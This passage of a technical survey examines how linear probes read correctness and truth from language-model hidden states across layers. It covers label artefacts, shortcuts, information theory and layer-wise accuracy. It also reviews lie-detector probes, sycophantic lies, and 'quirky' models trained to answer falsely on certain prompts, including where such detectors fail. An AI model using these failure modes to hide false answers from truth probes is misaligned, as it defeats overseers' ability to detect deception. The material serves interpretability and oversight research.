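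Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question holds difficulty constant. In 73 such pairs, the correctness probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for token confidence and question features combined. Difficulty therefore cannot fully explain the probe's accuracy, at least for this model on this task.

The probe may still have picked up only a narrow signal when comparing answers to the same question. Kirin found that the incorrect answer reached its conclusion first in 78% of 237 pairs. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. It seems mostly to have detected answers that were about to reach a wrong conclusion early. The probe ranked 53% of same-question pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% on another version of Ouro, and both intervals included chance.

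The visible text also contained much of the same information. DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to classify the prompt and the same 48 tokens, reached an AUROC of 0.770 on the 599 puzzles, compared with 0.758 for the probe. On the harder set, it reached 0.701, compared with 0.683 for the probe. It ranked 72% of the 73 pairs correctly, while the probe ranked 74% correctly and a much simpler classifier based on words and short strings of letters ranked 75% correctly. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B reached only 0.552 on the 599 puzzles, so a researcher who compared the probe with no other text classifier would have credited the hidden states with a large advantage. On finished answers, a selector that used only surface features such as length also did about as well as the probe.

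### Labels that measure something else

Kirin's first mathematics experiment used a short token limit, which cut off many solutions and left a large share of the labels wrong. Of 2,400 answers, Kirin counted 747 that were right but labeled "incorrect", about four-fifths of all the answers with that label. Answer length alone predicted the experiment's labels with an AUROC of 0.687, better than the model's confidence at 0.569. Cut-off answers may explain much of length's predictive power.

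Where each text was cut off gave another clue to its label. To hide the answer from the probe, Kirin ended each text at the final-answer line or just before the reference number first appeared, whichever came first. A correct solution normally contains that number and an incorrect one often does not, so the cutoff depended partly on whether the solution was correct.

The text given to a probe can also be cut off too late, after the model has stated its conclusion. In an earlier test on the logic puzzles, the probe received everything before the line headed "FINAL ANSWER". Kirin later found that 56% of the readable answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. A probe on such text may be checking a finished answer rather than predicting one. That is useful for deciding whether to trust the answer, but it does not support a claim about what the model represents beforehand. Kirin's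 48-token test was designed to address this problem and used an automatic detector to remove answers that had stated a conclusion early. The detector missed one format, a heading in bold type, which let 15 answers through, but removing them changed the gain only from 0.243 to 0.253.

Probe results also depend on which answer is graded when a model gives several. The original labels on the 599 puzzles graded the last answer, although the model often kept writing after it had answered. Grading the first final answer instead changed 77 of 1,745 labels, or about 4%. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.758 to 0.777, while the DeBERTa text reader's fell from 0.770 to 0.523. Changing this small share of labels therefore changed whether the hidden states appeared to hold more information than the visible text, though the figures are uncertain because the test set then contained only 29 incorrect answers.

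Purely random errors behave in a more predictable way. If correct and incorrect answers are equally common and a share ε of the labels is flipped at random in the test set, a probe with a true AUROC of A will measure

0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(A − 0.5).

Flipping 10% of labels at random lowers an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.82. The effect of systematic label errors can't be calculated from the error rate alone. If the errors correlate with length, they lower the score of a probe that detects correctness and can raise the score of one that detects length.

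### Features that accompany truth in one dataset

A probe can also learn a real property of the hidden states that merely coincides with truth in the training data. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two methods for detecting truth from hidden states, one by Azaria and Mitchell and the other by Burns and colleagues. Both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways in experiments on LLaMA 30b (the model is specified in the short version, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*). For instance, Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of statements like those they had been trained on. The paper also argues on conceptual grounds that such methods would probably fail even if language models do have beliefs.

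Negation is a good way to test whether a probe detects truth or association. "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, but both join two names that often occur together. A probe that detects the association will classify plain statements correctly and negated ones incorrectly.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found this reversal in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on similar statements. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. In the middle layers, they began to work on both kinds of statement.

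A simple model of the hidden states, due to Bürger and colleagues (2024), explains how this can happen:

h = μ + τ(g + p·q).

Here μ is the average state and τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The number p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g marks truth in either form, while q marks it in one direction for plain statements and in the opposite direction for negated ones. A mass-mean probe trained on plain statements has weights 2(g + q). On negated statements, the average score of the true ones minus that of the false ones is

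2(g + q) · 2(g − q) = 4(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²).

If q is longer than g, the result is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. If q and g are equally long, the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones on average. Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related variation that each direction explained. At layer 7, q accounted for about 0.38 and g for about 0.1. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33, and in deeper layers g accounted for more than q. Accuracy on plain statements did not reflect this change because it stayed near its maximum.

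Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure on negation to the language models rather than the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, worked on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. To check that the truth direction was not an artifact of the probes, they also tried a Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, where the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.58, against 1.0 with the trained weights.

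Two choices by Bao and colleagues weaken the conclusion that larger models represent truth more consistently. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which only requires a probe to do better than chance. They also probed each model at a single layer. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched in the instruction-tuned version. A probe at a deeper layer of the smaller model might have succeeded on more topics.

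Probes can also miss some types of lies in larger models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth but did not detect sycophantic lies, in which the model goes along with a user's mistaken view, or what the paper calls expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, well below chance. But a probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. A failed transfer therefore shows that one probe's direction was too narrow. A more general direction may still exist in the same hidden states, whether or not the model uses it.

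The direction a probe finds depends largely on its training texts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes for truth, lying and deception on conversations in which the model plays a character who contradicts the facts. All eight are linear and differ mainly in their training data. A probe trained on bare factual statements can be less accurate when the same kind of statement appears in a chat, so the study adds a version adapted to the chat format. Some probes that their developers present as deception detectors were actually trained to detect lies.

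### Which of these can make accuracy fall with depth

Comparing layers on the same texts and labels keeps question difficulty and label faults fixed. Random label errors in the test set shrink the gap between each layer's accuracy and 0.5 by the same factor, so they cannot make accuracy fall with depth. A leak that every layer preserves, as in Fatima's model, raises accuracy at every layer and can hide a real decline. A shortcut can make accuracy fall only if it becomes harder for the probe to read in deeper layers.

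In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on ELMo, a linear probe's accuracy on real part-of-speech tags fell from 97.2% at the first layer to 96.6% at the second, a small decline that other studies had also found. Accuracy on random tags fell much further, from 71.2% to 65.2%, so selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer, which leaves the probe less able to use a word's identity as a clue to its part of speech. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy is weak evidence that it represents grammar better. The explanation fits less well for their other task, predicting which word each word depends on, where a bilinear probe's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.5% and its selectivity also fell, from 6.7 to 6.2.

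Surface differences between texts can strongly affect how probe accuracy varies with depth. *Excess Separability* uses probes to look for benchmark questions that were in a model's training data. Its baseline measures how well probes separate sets of texts for reasons unrelated to that exposure. On real models, this baseline varied across layers by up to 29.1 percentage points, and it varied more when the texts differed more on the surface. Subtracting the same baseline from every layer would therefore leave a false rise or fall. Subtracting a separate baseline at each layer is better but noisy. One result went from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745 once the uncertainty in the baseline was included.

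Question difficulty and correlates of truth can also affect probe accuracy. A correctness probe may lose accuracy if a puzzle's length is easy to read from early layers but not from later ones, even though the model's representation of correctness has not changed. Accuracy can also fall if an early direction that tracks association fades before a more general truth direction is strong enough to replace it. In the experiments by Poulis and colleagues, the general direction replaced the early one in time, and accuracy on plain statements stayed high.

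When a looped model writes new answers at each number of loops, the texts, the labels and the mix of errors all change with the loop count. Kirin's version of Ouro solved 38% of a set of logic puzzles with one loop and 84% with two, counting a puzzle as solved if either of two answers was right. A probe trained and tested on the one-loop answers would face a different task from one trained and tested on the two-loop answers. Measured AUROC can also fall because label errors become more common. If a probe's true AUROC stayed at 0.90 while random errors rose from 5% to 15% of the labels, perhaps because more answers ran into the token limit, the measured value would drop from 0.86 to 0.78 under the formula above.

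A change in the data can lower a probe's score even when the probe works just as well. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, a task in which the best possible predictions are known exactly. The probes predicted a quantity needed for the calculation and were scored by R², the share of the variation explained. When the type of data changed, the score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling, or best possible score, also fell from 0.82 to 0.47 because the new data contained less information about the quantity. The share of headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%. Running every number of loops on the same fixed set of finished answers keeps the text-based ceiling constant. If accuracy still falls, the main alternative to a real loss of readability is that shortcuts fade with depth.

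## Why deeper computation can make information harder to read

Suppose newly fitted probes do worse at layer 30 than at layer 20 on the same finished answers, and shortcuts do not explain the difference. In a transformer, outright loss of information about which answers are correct is one of the less likely explanations.

### The data-processing inequality

The inequality in the previous section compared a hidden state with the text, and the same rule applies between two states. If a model computes a later state H₂ from an earlier state H₁ and nothing else, then, for any label Y,

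I(Y; H₂) ≤ I(Y; H₁),

where I is mutual information, as before. This is the **data-processing inequality**. The same ordering holds for the best possible accuracy, because anyone who has H₁ can compute H₂ from it and then apply whatever classifier works best on H₂.

Information about a label can therefore only stay the same or decrease with depth, but probe accuracy often rises. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted probes throughout ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. The probes' error rate fell from 94% after the first of its 16 blocks to 31% after the last. To explain this, they compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the bytes in the image file. The printout holds at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion quickly only from the photograph.

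For language models, the inequality is even less useful for predicting how probe accuracy changes with depth. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) assume that no two sentences produce the same hidden states. One could then, in principle, recover the sentence from the states, so the states hold exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does.

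Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of this assumption for ordinary transformers that generate text. Two different prompts can produce the same final hidden state at the last token only if the weights satisfy an exact equation. Random initial weights have zero probability of satisfying one, and gradient descent does not change that. The researchers found no identical last-token states in about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts. They also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2's hidden states without error. Their algorithm works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until the resulting state matches the observed one, so it needs the states at every position.

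von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the proof to each layer separately. Both proofs assume exact arithmetic. When von Strauss rounded the hidden states to 8 bits per number, all the sampled prompts still had distinct states. Rounding to 4 bits made a few of them coincide, mostly in deeper layers. Neither study tested a looped model, although the proofs rely on properties that looped transformers probably share.

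The text of a mathematical solution determines whether the solution is correct. If the last token's state identifies the text at every layer, it also determines the correctness label in principle, even in early layers that have done almost nothing to check the solution. The mutual information between the state and the label is then the same at every layer, so it cannot be used to tell whether a model has found an error or only encoded the text containing it.

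### What the inequality leaves out

A probe usually reads the state of a single token. Each layer updates that state using the states of earlier tokens, so the state can gain information from them. The data processing inequality rules out a gain only for the whole set of states taken together.

One example is OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the earlier moves. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used a linear probe to predict whether each square was empty. Its accuracy rose from 76.8% before the first attention step to 98.9% immediately after it, because each token names only one move and attention added information about the earlier ones.

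The inequality needs a similar qualification for looped models that re-read the prompt. In Huginn, a new state can contain as much information as the previous state and the prompt vectors e combined, so the first loop can add information that the random starting state lacked. In Ouro, the complete set of states at the end of one loop determines the next set, so the inequality applies from one loop to the next.

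### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced mutual information with a measure that depends on who or what is making the prediction. They start with a set 𝒱 of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions on a hidden state. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the state H is the lowest average loss that any predictor f in the set can achieve:

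H𝒱(Y | H) = lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | H), over all f in 𝒱.

The **usable information** is the reduction in this loss compared with predictors that receive no input:

I𝒱(H → Y) = H𝒱(Y) − H𝒱(Y | H).

If correct and incorrect answers are equally common, the best prediction made without any input has an average loss of 1 bit. If the best linear probe has an average loss of 0.6 bits, the state holds 0.4 bits of linearly usable information. If every possible predictor is allowed, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues require the set of allowed predictors to include ones that ignore their input, which ensures that usable information is never negative. Villuri and colleagues build on this measure in their definition, quoted earlier, of what a model "knows" at a layer.

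Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. With unlimited computation, anyone could decrypt it, so the encrypted and plain texts have the same mutual information with any label. But the encrypted text has almost no usable information for a realistic language-processing program, so decrypting it creates some. As *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, this doesn't contradict the inequality. Processing can also make information harder to use. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a state that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information but low usable information.

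### The same information in a nonlinear form

Let y be the label and s an unrelated feature, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. An early layer holds the pair (y, s), and a later layer replaces it with (s, s·y).

| y | s | Earlier state (y, s) | Later state (s, s·y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (+1, +1) | (+1, +1) |
| +1 | −1 | (+1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, +1) | (+1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, +1) |

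The later state still contains all the information about y, since multiplying its two numbers gives s·s·y = y. But a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of them. Both classes have the same mean in the later state, (0, 0), so logistic regression minimizes its loss by setting all weights to zero and predicting a probability of 0.5 for every case. Linearly usable information has fallen from 1 bit to 0, while mutual information is still 1 bit.

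A different straight line can still get three of the four cases right. The score 1 − h₁ + h₂ is 1, 1, −1 and 3 for the four rows, so only the last row is on the wrong side of zero. The score's AUROC is exactly 0.5, because one negative case scores below both positive cases and the other scores above both. No straight line can classify all four cases correctly, but a small neural network with one hidden layer could learn to.

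OthelloGPT encodes its board in much the same way. Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty reached only about 75%, while nonlinear probes reached 98% or more in later layers. Nanda and colleagues found that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc's colour depends on this and on whose turn it is, just as y depends on the product of two numbers above. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" or "empty" exceeded 99%. (The 75% resembles the three cases out of four only by coincidence, since it includes empty squares.)

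Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own version and tested both labels with linear probes. From layer 1 to layer 8, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.9% for colour but rose from 90.8% to 99.5% for "mine" and "yours". A researcher who tested only colour would have missed the improvement. However, colour was already hard to read linearly at layer 1, so the model did not turn a readable label into an unreadable one.

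*Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) comes closer to showing such a change with depth. Choi and colleagues trained probes on the layers of XLS-R, a 24-layer speech model, to identify which of 76 words a recording contained. The information that a linear probe could extract peaked in the middle layers. A network with 1,000 hidden units extracted more, and all the model's remaining layers, retrained as a probe, extracted still more. They conclude that the later layers still contain the word information, but in a nonlinear form.

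The strongest probe shrinks with depth because fewer layers remain to retrain, and its estimate drops steeply near the last layer. Removing words with few recordings made the peak in the linear probe results fade, so the peak may partly reflect a shortage of training examples.

### A signal that other variation outweighs

Suppose the average states for correct and incorrect answers are a distance d apart, and individual states scatter around each average with a standard deviation of σ in every direction. If the scatter is Gaussian and the classes are equally common, the best boundary lies halfway between the averages. A probe misclassifies an answer when its state strays more than d/2 towards the other class, so

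accuracy = Φ(d/2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With d = 2 and σ = 1, accuracy is Φ(1), or 84%. Doubling σ lowers it to Φ(0.5), or 69%, and lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.76.

Only the ratio of d to σ matters, so a layer that doubles both doesn't make the information harder to read. Hidden states tend to grow with depth. In Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found that the distances between the states of the most similar prompts grew roughly in proportion to the size of the states.

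The "noise" here is variation in the hidden state caused by differences in topic, wording, length and other ways texts differ. It isn't random, because a model normally computes the same state each time it runs on the same text. Layers add updates to the hidden state, so an update can leave the signal unchanged but make it harder to read by adding unrelated variation.

The information may still be recoverable, even by a linear function. For example, if a state consists of the two numbers y + n and n, where n is unrelated to y, the first number alone can be a poor guide to y, but subtracting the second from it gives y exactly. A probe has to learn such corrections from examples, and it may need many examples when the hidden state has thousands of numbers.

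The number of examples matters even without such corrections. For a mass-mean probe on states of p numbers, trained on n texts split equally between the classes, the accuracy is roughly

Φ( (d/2σ) / √(1 + 4pσ²/(nd²)) ).

The table applies this to states of 2,048 numbers, as in Ouro, with d = 2.

| Training texts | Accuracy with σ = 1 | Accuracy with σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 76% | 59% |
| 20,480 | 83% | 66% |
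| Unlimited | 84% | 69% |

Usable information corresponds to the bottom row because Xu and colleagues define it by the best predictor in the set, however hard that predictor is to find. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) define a related quantity for a predictor trained on a given number of examples. This quantity approaches usable information as the number of examples increases, but it can be negative when there are few, since a poorly trained predictor may do worse with the state than without it. In their experiments on grammatical labels, the high-dimensional states of the language model BERT yielded less information than a simple categorical model when there was very little training data. They recommend measuring how the quantity grows with the number of examples.

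### A signal that changes direction

A probe carried over from an earlier layer only measures the signal along its own weights. If the direction that separates the classes turns by an angle θ, the distance between them along the old direction shrinks to d cos θ, and

accuracy of the old probe = Φ(d cos θ / 2σ).

Turning the signal by 60 degrees halves that distance. With d = 2 and σ = 1, the old probe's accuracy drops from 84% to 69%. It falls to chance at 90 degrees and to 31% at 120 degrees, while a newly fitted probe still reaches 84% at every angle.

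These figures apply when the midpoint between the classes stays in place and the noise is equal in all directions. If the signal turns towards a noisier direction, even a newly trained probe will lose accuracy.

The old probe's 69% is the same accuracy that doubling the noise produced, so its score alone cannot distinguish the two causes, but fitting a new probe can. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives an extreme case in which a state holds the label twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Deleting that copy makes the probe useless, but a new probe can read the second one perfectly. Jiang found the same pattern in small trained models after deleting the direction that a probe had used. In a transformer that tracked the nesting of brackets, new probes had an accuracy of 1.000 both before and after the deletion. In another type of model, which tracked whether a count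 was odd or even, accuracy was 0.987 before and 0.988 after.

A probe's accuracy on a different layer can also depend on whether that layer comes before or after the one it was trained on. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) tested probes on models that make predictions from tables of data. The probes worked better when moved to later layers than when moved to earlier ones. The paper's interpretation is that later layers keep the earlier information and add new features to it.

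### Telling the causes apart

These examples and the movement of information between tokens suggest five possible causes of a fall in probe accuracy. More than one can affect the same model.

| Possible cause | Measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe is stale | Fit a new linear probe at the later depth | The new probe restores the accuracy |
| Other variation outweighs the signal | Fit the new probe on more texts | Accuracy rises with more training texts |
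| The model has re-encoded the label | Fit the same kind of nonlinear probe at both depths | Nonlinear accuracy holds steady while linear accuracy falls |
| The information is at another token or layer | Fit probes at other positions and layers | The label is readable there |
| The model has discarded the information | Try larger probes on all positions, and the model's own later layers | None of them recovers the label |

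Training a linear probe on more texts will not restore all the accuracy if the classes overlap along every direction the probe can use. Researchers can check whether the signal has weakened by comparing the distance between the class averages with the scatter around them, on texts held out from training.

A nonlinear probe that is too small may miss a complicated encoding, but one that is powerful enough could reconstruct the text from the hidden state and work out the label itself. Its accuracy would then stay level at every depth, whatever the model had done. Pimentel and colleagues argue for always using the most accurate probe available, but acknowledge that a perfect probe would reveal something about language and nothing about the particular hidden states. Testing a range of probe sizes is therefore more informative than testing one, especially if the researcher also trains each probe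 on the input embeddings.

Information can fade from one token's state but remain elsewhere in the model. At layer 21, attention lets later tokens copy the label from an earlier token's layer-20 state. The label may then fade from the earlier token's state without affecting the final answer. A probe that reads only the earlier token's position would become less accurate.

It is hard to prove that a network has discarded information, because an untried probe might still find it, but there is good evidence of real loss in image networks. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tried to reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from that layer's output in nine networks. In seven of them, a linear decoder recovered nearly all of the variance in the first layer's input but only 10% to 40% in the last layer's, counting only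 layers that combine neighbouring positions. Recovery was worst where a layer squeezed many directions of variation into few outputs. Wider, nonlinear decoders recovered more from such layers, so the linear figures are lower bounds on what can be recovered.

Alain and Bengio had found that the class label became steadily easier to read in ResNet-50, one of those seven networks. A network can therefore lose detail about its input while making a label more readable. The result may not carry over to transformers, whose hidden states keep the same width across layers and whose layers add to the state instead of replacing it.

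Language models discard information when they turn output scores into an answer. Villuri and colleagues apply the data-processing inequality to the steps from the final hidden state to the answer margin and from the margin to YES or NO. When their small model answered YES to every question, the last step removed all the margin's information about which conclusions were valid.

The most direct evidence that information was not lost is that later layers recover it. If probe accuracy falls at layer 20 of an ordinary transformer and recovers at layer 30, the complete set of layer-20 states must have held enough information for the recovery. The same reasoning applies between loops in Ouro, but not in Huginn, which receives the prompt again at each loop and could have recovered the information from it. If a model is asked "is this correct?" about a solution and answers correctly, that is weaker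 evidence about any single hidden state, because the question's tokens can draw on the whole solution and the model may work out the answer afresh.

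## Probe accuracy across the layers of ordinary language models

Alain and Bengio found in 2016 that probe error in the image classifier ResNet-50 fell with depth, except for one rise of one percentage point between neighbouring blocks. The probes were trained to predict the same object categories as the network. Training the network pushes its last layer to make those categories linearly separable, which also makes them easier to decode from earlier layers. Probe error can also fall with depth before any training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, it fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random.

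A language model is trained to predict the next token from the state of its last layer. The next token may well be a full stop after both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy", so training puts little direct pressure on the last layer to keep the truth of the statement linearly readable at the statement's last token. Probe accuracy may therefore fall in the last layers because they specialise in output and make other information harder to read.

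### Accuracy that peaks and then falls

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, measured a fall in probe accuracy at deeper layers in six models. Marín wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, each with one correct and one incorrect single-token answer. One asks whether a retired 68-year-old client should buy high-yield bonds or treasury bonds. Marín appended each answer to its question and trained a new probe at every layer to predict from the answer token's hidden state whether the answer was correct.

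| Model | Depth of peak | Peak accuracy | Last-layer accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 35% | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 21% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41% | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.12 |

The losses are about as large as the standard deviation across cross-validation folds, which was 0.05 to 0.09 at the peak. Measuring from the peak also produces some loss even when the true curve is flat. All six models still lost at least 0.07, which is notable, but they answered the same questions, so they are not six independent tests. A seventh model, Qwen2 1.5B, stayed at chance, probably because its tokenizer split some answers into several tokens and the probe read the wrong one.

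The late-layer fall in probe accuracy also depends on the measure. When Marín trained and tested probes within one subject, their AUROC was nearly perfect from the early-middle layers onward, so probes could still separate correct from incorrect answers in the late layers, at least within a subject.

GPT-2, which has 12 layers, shows a much sharper peak on a simpler task. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) gave it texts containing a rising sequence, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", and trained probes to predict the next numeral. Numbering layers from 0, accuracy was 29.4% at layer 7, 75.3% at layer 8 and 94.3% at layer 9, then dropped in the remaining layers. The jump came where an attention head in layer 9 computes the number that follows the last numeral. A six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2 had a similar peak of 77.6% at layer 4.

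Probes for truth are also often most accurate in the middle layers. Adarsh and colleagues found this in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and accuracy was usually low in the early layers.

*Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest set of models, 16 in all, with 90 million to 32 billion parameters. Its probes predicted whether five retrieved documents were sufficient to answer a question, insufficient, or contradictory. Their test accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91, while a classifier that used only the words scored 0.36, close to the one-third expected by chance. Accuracy peaked in the middle or upper-middle layers of most models, but unusually early in the smallest, Falcon-H1-Tiny-90M, and the largest, OLMo-3.1-32B.

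### Accuracy that holds, rises or recovers

In the same GPT-2 model, probe accuracy fell in the late layers for the next numeral but not for the numerals already in the text. Probes for individual earlier numerals reached about 73% accuracy at layer 5 and 100% from layer 6 onward. For probes that predicted the whole list at the last token, accuracy rose from 7.6% at layer 5 to 70.1% at layer 7 and stayed high. Haskins and Adams infer that the model preserves the sequence for later use. The late fall is therefore not a general property of GPT-2's last layers or of linear probes on them.

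Kazei makes a similar comparison with more natural questions. The probes read the last prompt token in the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B, before the model wrote anything. The last column gives the range of layers whose accuracy was within one standard deviation of the best.

| What the probe predicts | Best layer | Accuracy | Layers about as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question concerns events after the training data ends | 13 | 98.2% | 10–20 |
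| Answer will be correct, all questions | 18 | 82.4% | 10–28 |
| Answer will be correct, older facts only | 18 | 84.8% | 9–28 |
| Answer will be correct, obscure older facts only | 7 | 80.5% | 1–28 |
| Model will refuse rather than answer wrongly | 28 | 89.4% | 16–28 |

Only the probe for recent events clearly lost accuracy by the last layer, and its accuracy was still high there. The correctness probes scored best in the middle layers or earlier, but did about as well at the last layer. For obscure facts, layer 7 scored highest, but nearly every other layer was about as good. The refusal probe improved all the way to the last layer, where it beat the best predictor that didn't use hidden states by 7.4 percentage points. A researcher who studied only one of these labels could conclude that information in this model fades, stays level or grows with depth, depending on the label.

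On tasks that depend on a text's meaning, the middle layers can perform worse than the layers before and after them. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested every layer of next-token models from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, and of two models built to produce sentence embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts), on a standard benchmark of classification, search and similarity tasks. On most types of task, performance in the next-token models improved at first, dipped at around 40% to 60% of depth, and recovered near the top. The best layer was usually among the last few, but not always the last. Ranking a given list of search results worked about equally well at every depth, and grouping similar texts generally improved with depth.

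This valley overlaps the depths at which most of Marín's probes peaked. The results may differ because the two studies used different vectors. Marín read the state of a single answer token, whereas the valley appeared most clearly when Rizwan and colleagues averaged the states of all tokens. In one test, they checked whether a sentence was closer to its paraphrase than to a sentence with similar wording but a different meaning. Results from averaged states often dipped in the middle layers, while results from last-token states mostly stagnated or improved slowly there.

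The input words also became harder to decode in the valley, before the meaning had become easier to decode. Probes that identified the input token from its own hidden state were most accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate around the middle. Their accuracy partly recovered later, then declined again near the end.

### Do the last layers specialise in output?

If probe accuracy falls in the late layers because those layers specialise in producing output, probes for labels closely tied to the next token should stay accurate to the last layer. The refusal probe fits this prediction. Qwen3-1.7B's refusals mostly start with "As" (for example, "As of my knowledge cutoff"), and the last prompt token's state determines that first word. The probe for recent events, whose label is less closely tied to the next word, peaked at layer 13.

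The next numeral in GPT-2 is an exception, because it is what the model should output. On average, GPT-2 gave the correct numeral an output score 6.12 higher than the last numeral in the text, which corresponds to odds of about 450 to 1 in favor of the correct one. The researchers probed each layer before its feed-forward step, which works on one position alone. If they probed the final token in the late layers, as they did in the related tests, the answer must still have been in that state in some form. In that case, the late fall in probe accuracy reflects how the state encodes the numeral or how well the researchers could fit the probe, not a loss of the answer.

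Changing what a model learns to output should also change its late layers. The two embedding models support this. They are trained to produce useful vectors for whole texts instead of next-token predictions, and their performance rose sharply after the middle layers. But the next-token models also recovered near the top, which output specialisation alone would not predict. Further training after pretraining changes a model's answers, yet Huq and colleagues found nearly the same curve in four versions of OLMo-2-1B. The later versions were slightly more accurate, at 0.77 to 0.78 compared with 0.75, but peaked in a similar range of layers.

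The timing of the model's preferences in Marín's experiment fits the explanation better. After an incorrect answer, the logit lens gave the incorrect token up to about 11.5 times the probability of the correct one. This preference was strongest at 85% to 100% of depth, long after probe accuracy had peaked. Marín notes that the model may have been rejecting the incorrect answer or conforming to a token it was forced to carry.

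Specialisation should also develop during training. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested Pythia-1.4B at seven checkpoints from its pretraining. The model read a list that assigned tasks to names, then some distracting words, and had to give the task for one name. The gap between the best layer's probe accuracy and the last layer's grew at every checkpoint and reached 0.317. Probe accuracy at the last layer was still about 0.38, more than twice the accuracy of guessing among the six listed tasks.

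Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the gap does not show that information disappears at the last layer. They also compared a classifier trained on the last hidden state with one trained only on the model's output scores for the candidate tasks, and found no detectable difference between the two on questions that the finished model got wrong. The test was small, with 20 training examples per task and 193 wrong answers, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

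### Models trained to answer falsely

Training a model to give false answers lets researchers separate the truth from the model's output. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers built 96 such models from eight base models and twelve datasets.

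Researchers trained probes on prompts with a character named Alice, where the model's answer matches the truth, and tested them on prompts with a character named Bob, using questions where the two characters disagree. In the middle layers, the probes usually kept tracking the truth. In later layers, they sometimes followed Bob's false answer instead, which fits the idea that the model's planned output becomes more prominent near the end.

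The truth had not become much harder to read, however. When Mallen and colleagues trained new probes on the last layer with correct labels for Bob's prompts, the AUROC was 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. The last layer contained enough information to recover both the truth and the false answer, but a probe trained only on Alice's prompts had no examples that distinguished the two. Probes can therefore stay accurate on ordinary prompts in the late layers while the property they have learned changes from truth to planned output, so the change would not show up as a fall in accuracy.

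### Correct predictions that later layers overwrite

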